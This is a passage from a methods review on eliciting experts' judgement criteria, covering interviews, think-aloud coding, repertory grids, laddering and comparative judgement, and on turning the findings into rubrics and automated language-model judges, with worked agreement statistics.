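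Questions about tricks of the trade can bring out rules that experts never thought to write down. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunchtime. Hoffman remarks that a formal operating procedure would hardly allow such a rule. The rule is precise enough for a newcomer to use on the first day, but it wouldn't help in another city. Some of the clinician's shortcuts may be just as local. For example, if her trainees all learn from one handbook, she may learn a lot about how a page was written from a phrase copied out of that handbook.

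In a simulation interview, the expert works through a prepared case supplied by the interviewer, names the main events and judgements, and then answers questions about each one. The interviewer asks how she saw the situation, which cues she used, and what mistakes a less experienced person might make. To find the clinician's criteria, the interviewer would use a trainee's page as the case. Several clinicians can read the same page, so if one approves of it and another does not, the interviewer can find out what each noticed.

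Questions about novices' mistakes tend to produce penalties. If the clinician says, "A junior doctor marking this would be impressed by all the tests," this suggests that proposing a test should earn nothing without an explanation of what its result would change.

The interviewer gathers the answers into a table of cognitive demands, with a row for each difficult part of the task. The clinician's table might look like this, with an extra column on the right for the criteria.

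| Difficult judgement | Why it is difficult | Likely mistake by a novice | Cues she uses | Criterion it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the remaining doubt acceptable? | It depends on the patient as well as the argument | Passing any page with the right diagnosis | Age, blood pressure, length of the proposed wait | The plan rules out any plausible and fatal alternative before it allows a delay |
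| Has the trainee left something out? | The omission is not on the page | Trusting a tidy account | Findings that all agree | The argument reports the findings in the notes that count against its diagnosis |
| Do the tests serve a purpose? | A long list of tests looks thorough | Rewarding the number of tests | A test with no stated reason | The argument says what each proposed test could change |

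Militello tested whether beginners could use these interviews with 23 psychology graduate students who were new to cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Experts in those fields and cognitive psychologists rated the resulting material without knowing which interview group the students were in. The ratings suggested that the students could get accurate and relevant information about how the experts thought, but they don't show how much the students missed.

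### The think-aloud session

A think-aloud session depends less on memory because the clinician speaks while she reads. Following Ericsson and Simon, the researcher asks her to say her thoughts aloud without explaining them.

The expert first practises thinking aloud on an unrelated task, such as counting the windows in her house from memory, until she voices her thoughts as they come instead of describing her method. The researcher then records her thinking aloud as she reads a set of pages. If she falls silent, the researcher says only "keep talking", because asking "Why do you say that?" would turn the session into an interview.

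Afterwards the researcher transcribes the recording and divides it into segments, usually one for each thought. Part of the clinician's transcript might run, "Ten days after surgery, yes. Heart attack, good, he's got the heart tracing. That's the second time he's told me about the tracing." Coders then sort the segments into categories, for example by whether the clinician is restating the page or judging it.

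"Heart attack, good, he's got the heart tracing" is clearly a judgement, and it leads to the criterion "the argument gives a finding against each alternative it names". The remark about hearing something twice is harder to code, because the speaker may be complaining about repetition or only keeping her place. A coder looking for criteria will be inclined to interpret it as a complaint.

For this reason two people should code the same segments separately. Their raw agreement can look better than it is, because two coders who both use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a common correction:

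κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of segments on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder marks 30 of 100 segments as judgements and 70 as something else, and they agree on 86. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.67. A high kappa means that the coders understood the clinician's words in the same way, not that the quality she mentioned influenced her verdict. Frequent mention doesn't show that either, because she might comment on spelling on every page and never fail anyone for it.

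### Essay raters thinking aloud

Marking essays is probably the well-studied task closest to the clinician's. *Decision Making While Rating ESL/EFL Writing Tasks* (Cumming, Kantor and Powers, 2002) reports a study in which a team of ten experienced raters thought aloud while rating 60 essays by learners of English, with no set scoring criteria. The team used the transcripts to build a framework of raters' decisions, and later applied it to raters whose experience was with native speakers' writing. Both groups made similar kinds of decisions, but the specialists in English as a foreign language paid more attention to language than to ideas and organisation, while the other group divided its attention more evenly. Raters also attended more to ideas and organisation in essays they scored high than in essays they scored low, a difference that a list with one fixed weight for each criterion would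 miss.

In *Assessment Criteria in a Large-Scale Writing Test* (2002), Lumley studied four trained and reliable raters who had a rubric. They thought aloud while scoring 24 texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. The raters went through much the same stages, but the rating scale did not cover every problem they met, and they had to reconcile its wording with their first impression of a text, which influenced them heavily. A rater who thinks aloud with a rubric may therefore sometimes be looking for words to fit a verdict she has already reached. It would be safer to record the clinician before she sees a rubric.

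In *Cognitive Task Analysis as a Tool to Enhance Raters' Reliability*, Calvo Jiménez and González Ramírez (2025) used several of these techniques on an admission test at the University of Costa Rica. Four raters recorded their thoughts while scoring three essays each, listened to the recordings, expanded on them in written reports, and then answered an interviewer's questions. All four scored one essay in common, giving it 13, 11, 12 and 9 points out of 13.

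For the second stage the researchers kept only two raters, partly because they were available and partly because their scores for that essay, 11 and 12, were close. Keeping the two who gave 13 and 9 would have been more useful for learning why raters disagree, although choosing close scorers made sense for running an exam. The researchers also told the second-stage raters to comment on particular matters, such as possible bias, which goes beyond thinking aloud. The resulting categories, such as "error recognition" and "scoring inconsistencies", describe how the raters work more than what they think makes an essay good. The researchers left the results for later training programmes to use, so the study provides no evidence yet that they improve agreement between raters.

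They also cite a 2011 study by Barkaoui, in which thinking aloud changed how severely some raters scored. It drew their attention to small problems such as spelling and grammar and away from understanding the text as a whole. Studies of other tasks found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance on average, but rating may be an exception. One precaution is to have the clinician judge some comparable pages silently and check whether she is equally strict.

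### What experts leave out, and how many to ask

Experts leave out much of what they do when they simply describe it. Calvo Jiménez and González Ramírez repeat a widely quoted estimate that experts may omit up to 70% of the critical information when they tell others how to do a task.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues found a similar figure for trauma surgeons in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012). They asked surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids at hand, and one had a structured interview. The surgeons who did not have the interview omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. Only one surgeon had the interview, so some of the apparent omissions may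 be differences in how surgeons work.

Chao and Salvendy (1994) had a firmer standard because they recorded what their experts did. Six expert programmers worked through troubleshooting tasks and then explained their strategies. No single programmer reported more than 41% of their diagnostic actions, 53% of their debugging actions or 29% of their interpretations. Pooling all six programmers' reports raised these figures to 87%, 88% and 62%. Judging an argument is probably most like interpretation, which the experts reported least completely.

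These figures don't directly measure how much accuracy a list of criteria loses through omissions. A surgeon who omits a step when describing an operation may leave a student unable to finish it, but a list that lacks one of the clinician's criteria may still predict most of her verdicts, because pages that fail on that criterion often fail on others too.

Pooling also works better for procedures than for criteria. The surgeons were all performing the same operation, so one surgeon's description can fill the gaps in another's. But if one clinician rejects pages for overconfidence and another admires decisiveness, combining their criteria gives a list that neither uses. It seems best to keep each expert's list separate at first, and to continue interviewing until further interviews add few new criteria.

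Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, argues that we need a sound way to decide who is an expert before we can ask how many experts are enough. He rejects the common rule that ten years in a job makes someone an expert. He recommends using at least two, ideally three, of five kinds of evidence: career interviews, professional qualifications or achievements, measured performance, colleagues' reports of whom they ask for help, and cognitive task analysis itself. For the clinician, it would help to know whether colleagues bring her difficult arguments to assess, since her record at diagnosis measures a different skill.

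Some successful projects have used very few experts. In one of NDMA's cases, researchers studied two expert operators of landmine detectors and designed training from what they found. Soldiers' detection rate rose from roughly 15–17% to 87% after 15 hours of this training. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the experts' knowledge and how much from practice.

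In *Cognitive Task Analysis-Based Training* (2013), Tofel-Grehl and Feldon pooled studies of training based on cognitive task analysis. Trainees who received it outperformed others by about 0.87 standard deviations on average, a large effect that varied with the method and the setting. This measures how much people learned, not how accurately the interviews recorded the experts' criteria. A list of criteria that is incomplete, or even partly invented, can still teach people more than the training they had before.

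These methods take a lot of time. The 14 sepsis interviews lasted up to two hours each, so they could have taken 28 hours of physicians' time, and the team then had to transcribe them and have at least two people analyse every incident. In the shorter interviews, the interviewer saves time by filling in tables during the conversation, although a dedicated note-taker is still useful for details that don't fit in the tables.

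### Language models as interviewers

Interviewers' and analysts' time makes up much of the cost, so researchers have tried giving both jobs to language models. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) found that GPT-4o's follow-up questions were generally no better or worse than human ones in interviews where analysts find out what people need from a new information system. But good individual questions don't guarantee a good interview. *Interview Bot* (Beltoft, Schneider-Kamp and Askegaard, 2025) found that a chatbot could collect meaningful data in open-ended interviews but sometimes fell short of a human interviewer.

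*Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, by van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach, is the test most relevant to cognitive task analysis. It compared human and AI interviewers, as well as human and AI analysts, who turned the interviews into structured maps of the concepts in a field. Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the AI interviews took 10 minutes and the human ones 35, but that the maps built from the AI interviews lacked about 20–30% of the concepts that the human interviews had produced. On average, the expert had never mentioned 19–32% of the AI-generated content. These figures are second-hand, and Johnson's review is not always careful with sources. For example, it gives none for its statement that experts omit 40–70% of key steps.

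If the figures are right, invented content is a more serious problem than omissions when collecting criteria. A later interview may supply a missing criterion, but a plausible invented one would look just like the clinician's own. Linking every criterion to the remark it came from would let a person check it. The models tested are well behind current ones, which may produce less invented content.

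Johnson also describes a 2019 program that analysed interview transcripts but was only about 47% accurate at finding the relevant phrases. Language models are probably much better at this now, but someone would still have to compare their coding with trained people's coding of the same transcripts.

Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, try to make a model interviewer better at following up what people bring up themselves. They score an interview by the formula

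U = αC − βL + γE

where C is how well the interview covers the planned topics, L is the burden of the questions on the interviewee, and E is how well it covers relevant topics that the interviewee introduced. The weights α, β and γ depend on what the interview is for. Every few turns, the system simulates several ways the conversation could continue and favours the one with the highest expected score. For the clinician, γ should be large, because the planned topics will mostly reflect criteria that the interviewer has already thought of.

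In tests with simulated interviewees, the system covered the planned topics 4.7% better than the best rival. In a study with 70 people from seven professions, participants rated its interviews as better and more adaptive than those of a baseline system, which was also a language model. The study didn't test whether either system would do as well as a graduate student who had taken Militello's six-hour workshop.

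## What does comparing cases add to an interview?

If an interviewer asks the clinician what makes a good diagnostic argument, she may say only that it should be well reasoned. But if the interviewer shows her the two trainees' pages and asks how they differ, she can point out that the first trainee gave a reason for ruling out a heart attack and the second never mentioned one. In a contrastive interview, the interviewer asks how specific cases differ and which difference decided the verdict.

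When the clinician is asked for a general standard, she has to summarise her memory of hundreds of pages, and Ericsson and Simon warned that such broad questions encourage people to theorise. When she compares two pages about the same patient, she can ignore everything they share. She can also see that one page leaves more doubt than the other without knowing how much doubt she would accept, but the comparison won't show what that limit is.

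The evidence that differences are easier to name comes mostly from practitioners' experience. Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise* includes part of an interview with a geologist. When the interviewer asked how he could tell that a rock was dacite, the geologist began describing how he would examine a specimen, then stopped to check whether he was supposed to say what dacite is. When asked later for the key difference between dolerite and granodiorite, he immediately named the quartz content.

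Researchers have noticed something similar with card sorting, in which people sort cards into groups, then sort them again on different grounds. When someone runs out of grounds, asking how two randomly chosen cards differ often produces more. *Making sense of card sorting data* (2005) says sorting brings out "semi-tacit" knowledge, roughly what people can put into words only when something prompts them. But people may name differences more readily without naming their real reasons any more accurately.

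### The repertory grid

The psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in 1955, drawing on his work as a counsellor. Science-Education-Research's *Construct repertory test (The method of triads)* describes the original version, in which clients named 20 or 30 people who fitted certain roles in their lives and then considered them three at a time. Kelly thought that people understand the world through dimensions between two opposites, such as trusting and suspicious. EduTech Wiki's *Repertory grid technique* notes that researchers have since used the method on many other subjects.

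Suppose the interviewer has four pages about the woman with the knee replacement. The first and second trainees wrote pages A and B. Page C contains findings against a heart attack and pneumonia but omits the raised temperature. Page D mentions a heart attack only in passing, but its writer admits that the temperature doesn't fit and says what scan result would prove the diagnosis wrong. A week earlier, the clinician approved of A and C and rejected B and D.

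The interviewer shows her A, B and C, and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. She puts A and C together because they "test other diagnoses", whereas B "settles on one". The interviewer writes down the two phrases as the poles of a dimension. The second phrase helps clarify the first, since the opposite of testing other diagnoses could also have been "gets to the point". The interviewer doesn't ask which pages are better, because the aim at this stage is to learn what she notices.

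The interviewer next shows her pages A, B and D. She says that A and D "admit what doesn't fit" and B "makes everything fit". Of B, C and D, she says that D "says what would change his mind" while the other two "sound certain". Four pages make only four possible sets of three, but twelve make 220. With more pages, the interviewer would show her only some of the sets and stop when new ones no longer produced new dimensions.

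She then rates every page on every dimension. Researchers often use a five- or seven-point scale, according to Science-Education-Research's *The repertory grid technique*. Here are her ratings on a five-point scale, with her earlier verdicts underneath.

| Dimension | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on one diagnosis (1) to tests several (5) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Makes everything fit (1) to admits what doesn't fit (5) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
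| Sounds certain (1) to says what would change the diagnosis (5) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Earlier verdict | Approve | Reject | Approve | Reject |

To look for redundant dimensions, the interviewer adds up the gaps between each pair of rows. The second and third rows differ only on page D, by 1 point. The first row differs from the second by 4 points and from the third by 5, out of a possible 16. So the second and third dimensions may be two names for one quality. The interviewer could ask whether the expert can imagine a page that admits what doesn't fit and still sounds certain. If she can, the interviewer should keep both dimensions and find or write such a page.

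Either pole can get the 5, so the interviewer also has to compare each row with the others reversed. If she had put "sounds certain" at 5, the third row would read 1, 5, 4, 1 and would differ from the second by 13 points, although it would contain the same information. Software has long made these comparisons for larger grids. *Rapid Prototyping Techniques for Expert Systems* describes one such set of programs, PLANET.

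A grid can also show that a dimension is missing. One of Shadbolt's geologists sorted 18 rocks in seven ways, by qualities such as grain size and colour, but always put dunite, lherzolite and peridotite together. If two pages have the same rating on every dimension but the clinician approved of only one, she has not yet named what separates them. The interviewer should show her those two pages next.

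In this grid, only the first dimension matches her verdicts, with ratings of 4 and 5 for the pages she approved and 1 and 2 for the others. The second doesn't, because she rejected D, which admits the awkward finding, and approved C, which leaves it out. But four pages are too few to rely on. Suppose each page is equally likely to have or lack some quality she doesn't care about. That quality would match all four of her verdicts, or their exact opposite, one time in eight. If she named 15 such qualities, about two would match by luck. With twelve pages, each quality's chance of matching falls to about one in 2,000.

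Her verdicts may also bias her ratings through the halo effect, so that she sees more testing of alternatives in a page she approved of. A colleague who doesn't know her verdicts should rate the pages too.

### Laddering and the flip question

In laddering, the interviewer starts from a dimension the expert has already named and asks why it matters. Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues (1994) describe it in *Laddering* as a structured questioning technique derived from the repertory grid. If the interviewer asks why a trainee should admit what doesn't fit, the clinician might say, "Because then I believe he's told me the rest." If asked why that matters, she might say that at night she sometimes has to act on a page before she has seen the patient. She seems to value the admission as a sign of full reporting. If so, a page that reports every finding might satisfy her even if they all fit.

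An interviewer can also go down the ladder by asking, for example, "How can you tell that a trainee has done it?" The expert might answer, "He names the finding and says what would explain it better," which is nearly a usable criterion. Shadbolt's version of laddering consists mostly of such questions. The interviewer asks for examples of a category, what several examples have in common, and the key difference between two of them, while drawing the answers as a diagram.

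Shadbolt warns that experts often give spurious justifications for valid decisions, so it would be reasonable to rely more on what the clinician says she looks for on the page than on her explanations of why a dimension matters.

In the flip question, the interviewer asks the expert for the smallest change that would reverse a verdict. The expert chooses which detail to change, so the question isn't limited to details the interviewer thinks of, as the what-if questions in a critical decision interview are.

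If asked what would make page B acceptable, the clinician might say, "Give me one line on why it isn't her heart and I'd pass it." If asked which omission would have made her reject page A, she might say, "The heart attack. I'd forgive him the temperature." In both answers she treats ruling out a heart attack as decisive, and they suggest that admitting the awkward finding is a merit but not a requirement. An interviewer who asked only about page A's strengths would probably have recorded the two as equally important.

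She is still predicting her own reactions, but she has named an edit that a researcher can test on other clinicians. If they still reject page B after the researcher adds the line about the heart, something else is wrong with the page.

### How much each technique yields

Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues (1995), in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, review three kinds of method: analysing experts' usual tasks, interviewing experts, and setting them contrived tasks that reveal their reasoning without necessarily asking about it. Shadbolt counts card sorting, repertory grids and laddering as contrived, because experts don't normally express their knowledge in these ways.

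Researchers at Nottingham University and their partners ran controlled comparisons in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In several of them, each participant had either an interview or a think-aloud session, and then did either laddering or a card sort. The researchers rewrote what participants said as rules of the form "if the grain size is large, then the rock is plutonic" and counted the clauses. They measured efficiency by dividing this count by the minutes spent on the session and on transcribing and coding it (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999, *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*).

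*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared structured interviews, think-aloud, card sorting and laddering as ways to elicit knowledge from eight experts on flint tools and eight on pottery. Think-aloud was the least efficient of the four. Corbridge and colleagues later compared four techniques for eliciting what 32 final-year medical students knew about diagnosing acute abdominal conditions, and laddering was the most productive.

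These rankings depend heavily on how the researchers counted time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of thinking aloud yields 120 clauses and takes five more hours to transcribe and code, while an hour of laddering yields 90 clauses and takes one more hour. Counting all the hours, laddering gives 45 clauses per hour and thinking aloud gives 20. But thinking aloud gives more per hour of the expert's time, which may be scarcer. In the real experiments, thinking aloud eventually captured a large amount of knowledge, some of it hard to get by other means. The contrived techniques tended to bring out different knowledge from the interviews and think-aloud sessions, which is a good reason to combine the two kinds.

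In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987) got fewer rules from a card sort than from an interview with an expert on lighting for factory inspections. A game of twenty questions, in which the expert had to ask for the information she needed to solve a problem, produced about as many rules as the interview. When they later sent her the rules, she accepted a similar proportion from each technique. Experts often feel they are performing badly at contrived tasks, but Shadbolt says their opinion of a technique is no guide to its value.

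A single session misses most of the relevant knowledge. When 32 geology students explained how to identify rocks, each covered only around 30% of it, although together they covered it well. They made very few mistakes when identifying the rocks, so ignorance doesn't explain the gaps.

Burton and colleagues also tried the same techniques on people who knew nothing about the field, and these people built plausible sets of rules from common sense alone. Counting clauses therefore can't distinguish expertise from sensible guessing, and a technique could seem productive partly because it encourages guessing. One precaution would be to have someone with no medical training complete a grid on the clinician's pages. Any dimension that both people name could still be one of her real criteria, but it would be weak evidence of her expertise.

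Most of these experiments also involved identification or diagnosis tasks, which usually have a right answer. The researchers didn't ask experts what they valued in other people's work.

### Reasons teachers give when they compare essays

In comparative judgement, assessors read two students' texts at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model combines many of these choices into a ranking. Some researchers also ask the assessors to write down their reasons for each choice.

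Lesterhuis and colleagues (2018), in *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, found that teachers mentioned a wide range of qualities, but organisation and argumentation informed most decisions. Almost all their statements referred to complex qualities like these. Half also referred to how well the writer had applied rules, presumably such as spelling and grammar rules.

Comparative judgement deliberately gives assessors no rubric, so the teachers had none to follow. But organisation and argumentation are standard headings in rubrics for this kind of essay, so the teachers' reasons seem to confirm the usual headings more than add to them. To write a useful rubric, someone would still have to ask the teachers what they saw in the better-organised text, much as an interviewer uses laddering to ask the clinician for specifics.

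Lesterhuis, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores*, looked for types of assessor among 64 people who compared argumentative texts. They found types that differed in how often assessors mentioned some qualities of the texts. But assessors of every type concentrated on argumentation and organisation, and an assessor's type only partly explained whether they mentioned a given quality. They conclude that comparing texts minimises the differences between assessors.

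Their result could also mean that what people mention depends largely on which two texts they compare. If two essays are equally well organised, people have little reason to mention organisation, however much they care about it. The number of mentions would then partly reflect how the essays differed, so it would be a mistake to use it directly as a rubric weight.

The 2018 study did not establish whether the qualities teachers named were related to the text they chose. A teacher might write "organisation" after choosing the worse-organised essay for some other reason. Examining the texts can help to answer this. *Using comparative judgement for the assessment of written texts in primary education* (2020) found that spelling errors had a medium-sized effect on how assessors judged pupils' texts. This is better evidence that spelling influenced their judgements than comments about spelling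 would be.

In a variant called benchmark rating, assessors compare each text with a few chosen examples of different quality. *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, by Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, examines both benchmark rating and pairwise comparison. A page that the clinician only just approved would make a useful benchmark. An interviewer could ask her how each new page differs from it, and learn something about how good a page must be for her to approve it, which comparing two arbitrary pages doesn't show.

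### How the choice of cases limits the answers

In a repertory grid, the expert names the dimensions, but the researcher usually chooses the cases, which limits the dimensions that can come up. EduTech Wiki repeats a claim that the grid lets researchers learn people's perceptions without interference or bias, but this is true only of the wording. None of the four pages in the example proposes a dangerous delay, so the clinician would never mention delay, even though she once rejected a page over the words "tomorrow morning". The interviewer needs pages that vary in many ways, including some that the clinician nearly approved or nearly rejected. Shadbolt suggests asking experts to sort problems into types before choosing which ones to use, and the clinician could sort pages in the same way.

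Experts can also change what they mean by a dimension partway through a session. Dacite is medium grained in one of the geology sessions in Shadbolt's chapter and fine grained in another. The sessions may have involved different geologists, but the mismatch shows why it is worth asking the clinician to rate a few pages twice.

The more serious problem is that people can name a difference that had nothing to do with their verdict. Participants in the choice-blindness experiment had compared two faces, and some still invented reasons. Keeping both cases in view may help because the judge can check an answer against them, but the judge can still name a real difference that didn't affect the verdict.

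Pages A and B differ on all three dimensions in the grid, so comparing them doesn't show which dimension matters to her. Pages C and D are more informative because their strengths lie on different dimensions. C tests other diagnoses but hides the awkward finding, while D does roughly the reverse. She approved of C, but the two pages may also differ in length or style, and either could have decided her verdict.

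## How do interview findings become criteria that others can apply?

After several interviews with clinicians, a researcher has remarks such as "he'd left two things out" and "give me one line on why it isn't her heart". The clinician who made these remarks knows what she meant, but a colleague who wasn't at the interview couldn't use them to grade a page. To turn the remarks into a rubric, the researcher groups them, drafts criteria, chooses scales, adds examples, and asks experts who didn't help write the rubric to try it. Where these experts disagree, the wording often has to change.

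### Writing the first draft

Even grouping the remarks takes judgement. Suppose three clinicians said, respectively, "he never says why it isn't her heart", "she rules out pneumonia just by saying so" and "he's too sure of himself". The first two are both objecting that a trainee dismissed an alternative without giving a reason. The third may mean the same thing or may be objecting to the trainee's tone, so the researcher has to go back to the page that prompted the remark. Recording who said what also helps, because a criterion that came from only one clinician may be a personal taste.

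ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of language models on professional tasks, has useful rules for wording criteria. Each criterion must cover a single requirement, name the specific content it asks for, and let a marker answer true or false. "The argument considers dangerous alternatives and is honest about doubt" breaks the first rule, because a page could do one without the other. "The argument gives a finding against a heart attack" satisfies all three, but it only suits patients who might be having one. *Xpertbench* can use such narrow criteria because each of its 1,346 tasks has its own rubric, most with 15 to 40 criteria. A single rubric for every page the clinician reads needs more general wording, which leaves more to the marker's judgment. *Xpertbench* also dropped tasks whose success depended on subjective preference, so its rules haven't been tested on questions like how much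 doubt is acceptable.

Its experts also use their professional judgement to give each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. People can be wrong about how much a quality affects them, as the readers of Updike's novel were, so it's best to treat such weights as guesses and check them against real verdicts.

Language models now often write the first draft of the criteria. In *Xpertbench*, a model drafts criteria from an expert's reference answer, and experts rewrite them. In *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri start from experts' comments on training materials at Amazon. Their system groups the comments into themes, then asks a model separately for each theme's definition, scoring scale, examples and validation standards.

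Someone still has to remove the criteria that nobody cares about. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) compared two tools for checking a model's outputs. SPADE chose its own criteria, while EvalGen used criteria that a person had confirmed. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, though each tool also rejected 39% of the good ones. On medical records, the tools caught the same share of bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The researchers confirmed the criteria themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how well an ordinary user would choose.

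The next decision is the scale. True or false is enough for whether a page mentions the raised temperature, but the remaining doubt comes in degrees. Each level then needs its own description, for example:

- 0: the patient could die if the diagnosis is wrong and the ward follows the plan
- 1: the plan is safe only if someone keeps watching the patient
- 2: the plan is safe even if the diagnosis is wrong

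In the method for codifying expert judgement introduced earlier, Goldfarb and colleagues also give markers space to write a reason for each rating. When two markers disagree, their reasons can show whether they read the criterion differently or noticed different things on the page.

Examples do much to explain a criterion, and the most useful ones are close to the boundary between passing and failing. If the criterion is giving a finding against an alternative diagnosis, the passing example could be "Her heart tracing is normal, so a heart attack is unlikely" and the failing one "a heart attack is unlikely". *Evalet* (2025), a tool for checking model judges, adds a third set for things the criterion should ignore. In its demonstration, a user decides that wordplay deserves a separate criterion and puts examples of it in the ignored set for creativity. The researcher who interviewed the clinician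 might put hedging words in the ignored set so that markers don't mistake them for evidence.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of recommendations for using language models as judges, advises people to document each criterion's definition and explain how they validated any new one. It also warns that a criterion developed in one setting may not suit another. For instance, a criterion written for hospital trainees may be too strict for a family doctor who has no scanner.

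### Measuring whether new experts agree

The people who test the rubric shouldn't be the ones who wrote it, because the writers share understandings that never reached the page. Researchers often measure the testers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement the researchers observed, and D_e is the disagreement they would expect if they reassigned all the ratings to the pages at random. Alpha is 1 when the markers always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

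Suppose two new clinicians judge whether the argument on each of ten pages gives a finding against every alternative it names. They both say yes to five pages and no to three, and disagree on two, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 2/10, or 0.20. Their twenty ratings contain twelve yeses and eight noes. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the chance of getting one of each if we draw two of those ratings at random, which is (2 × 12 × 8)/(20 × 19), or about 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.505, or about 0.60. Goldfarb and colleagues want at least 0.67, so this criterion would go back for revision even though the clinicians agreed on 80% of the pages.

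Alpha can be even lower when one answer is rare. If both clinicians say yes to nine pages and disagree on the tenth, they agree on 90% of the pages. But the pooled answers are nineteen yeses and one no, so D_e is 0.10, the same as D_o, and alpha is exactly 0. The clinicians have given no evidence that they can recognise a failing page. A useful test therefore needs plenty of failing pages, and Goldfarb and colleagues include extra examples of rare categories. Alpha resembles Cohen's kappa but also handles more than two markers, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are bigger than others.

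The researcher then looks at the two pages the clinicians disagreed on. Perhaps one trainee wrote "at her age a heart attack is unlikely", and only one of the clinicians counted age as a finding. The researcher can settle with the original clinician whether age counts as a finding, and add the sentence to the examples.

A clearer definition won't resolve a disagreement between two clinicians who value different things. Goldfarb and colleagues call such cases "reasonable pluralism" and refer them to a larger group of experts, who vote if they can't agree. This gives an automated judge one answer to learn, but it hides that good experts differ. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this loss and plan to address it.

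Revising a rubric until markers agree may replace a quality the clinician cares about with one that is easier to spot, such as whether a page contains the word "unlikely". After raising alpha, the researcher should check that the revised criteria still fit the clinician's original verdicts. Practice alone may not help much. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds grew familiar with the criteria but didn't necessarily become more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another.

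### A full test on news reporting

Goldfarb and colleagues took the process from interviews to an automated judge, using chatbot answers about news and politics. All five list an affiliation with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind. They argue that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", and the same caution applies to an evaluation company testing its own method.

Their interviews across several fields took several hundred hours. They report that experts from different professions tended to judge answers in a similar order. The experts first decided what kind of answer the question called for, then checked how the answer handled the question's premises, looked for signs of quality specific to the field, and finally assessed the answer as a whole. The group drafted standards from these interviews and refined the standards on examples until outside experts could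 apply them consistently.

To assess source quality, markers sort each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial. They also flag state-controlled outlets. Russia's RT is flagged, but the BBC is not, because it is editorially independent despite its state funding. A formula from the expert panel combines these labels into a score from 0 to 100.

Judging neutrality required a flowchart because what counts as neutral depends on the question. If a user asks for the case for one side, the chatbot should make it, and refusing counts against the chatbot. If a question contains a false premise, the chatbot should correct the premise without overcorrecting. Each rule comes with passing and failing examples, and with tests such as removing or substituting a phrase. The clinician's rule against delaying urgent treatment could be the first branch of a similar flowchart.

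Two experts who had not developed the standards then independently labelled a held-out test set, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The automated judge labelled the same items. Its score is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). For the state-control flag, precision is the share of the judge's flags that the experts agreed with, and recall is the share of the experts' flags that the judge also raised.

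| Label | Alpha between the two experts (95% interval) | Judge's F1, larger categories counting more | Judge's F1, all categories counting equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source type | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State control | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The source-type result is strong and barely changed between the set used to tune the judge and the test set. But telling a newspaper from a think tank takes more knowledge than judgement. Judging neutrality is closer to what the clinician does, and the interval for that result extends below the 0.67 floor. The state-control result fell from 0.93 on the tuning set to 0.69 on the test set, where few outlets had the flag. Political lean, which markers assessed only for answers that failed on neutrality, fell just below the floor.

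The paper concludes that its judges reproduce expert consensus about as well as experts agree with each other. The researchers had planned to measure both kinds of agreement with alpha, but they report the judges' test results as F1. Because alpha corrects for chance and F1 doesn't, the figures in the table can't show whether the conclusion is right.

The judge did much worse at ranking whole answers. When it averaged the quality of the sources in each answer, its ranking correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'. It would therefore often disagree with the experts about which of two answers has better sources. Perhaps most answers cited sources of similar quality, so a few wrong labels were enough to change the ranking.

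### Did the experts' reasoning make the difference?

Goldfarb and colleagues claim that encoding expert reasoning is "the critical step that prompt engineering alone cannot replace". They support this by comparing their expert-guided judge with two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which each had to devise their own way of scoring sources. In identifying bad sources, the judge's agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. Its ranking of individual sources had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.59 for Codex and 0.27 for Claude Code. The judge's correlation for whole answers was weak, at 0.37, but still more than twice what either agent achieved.

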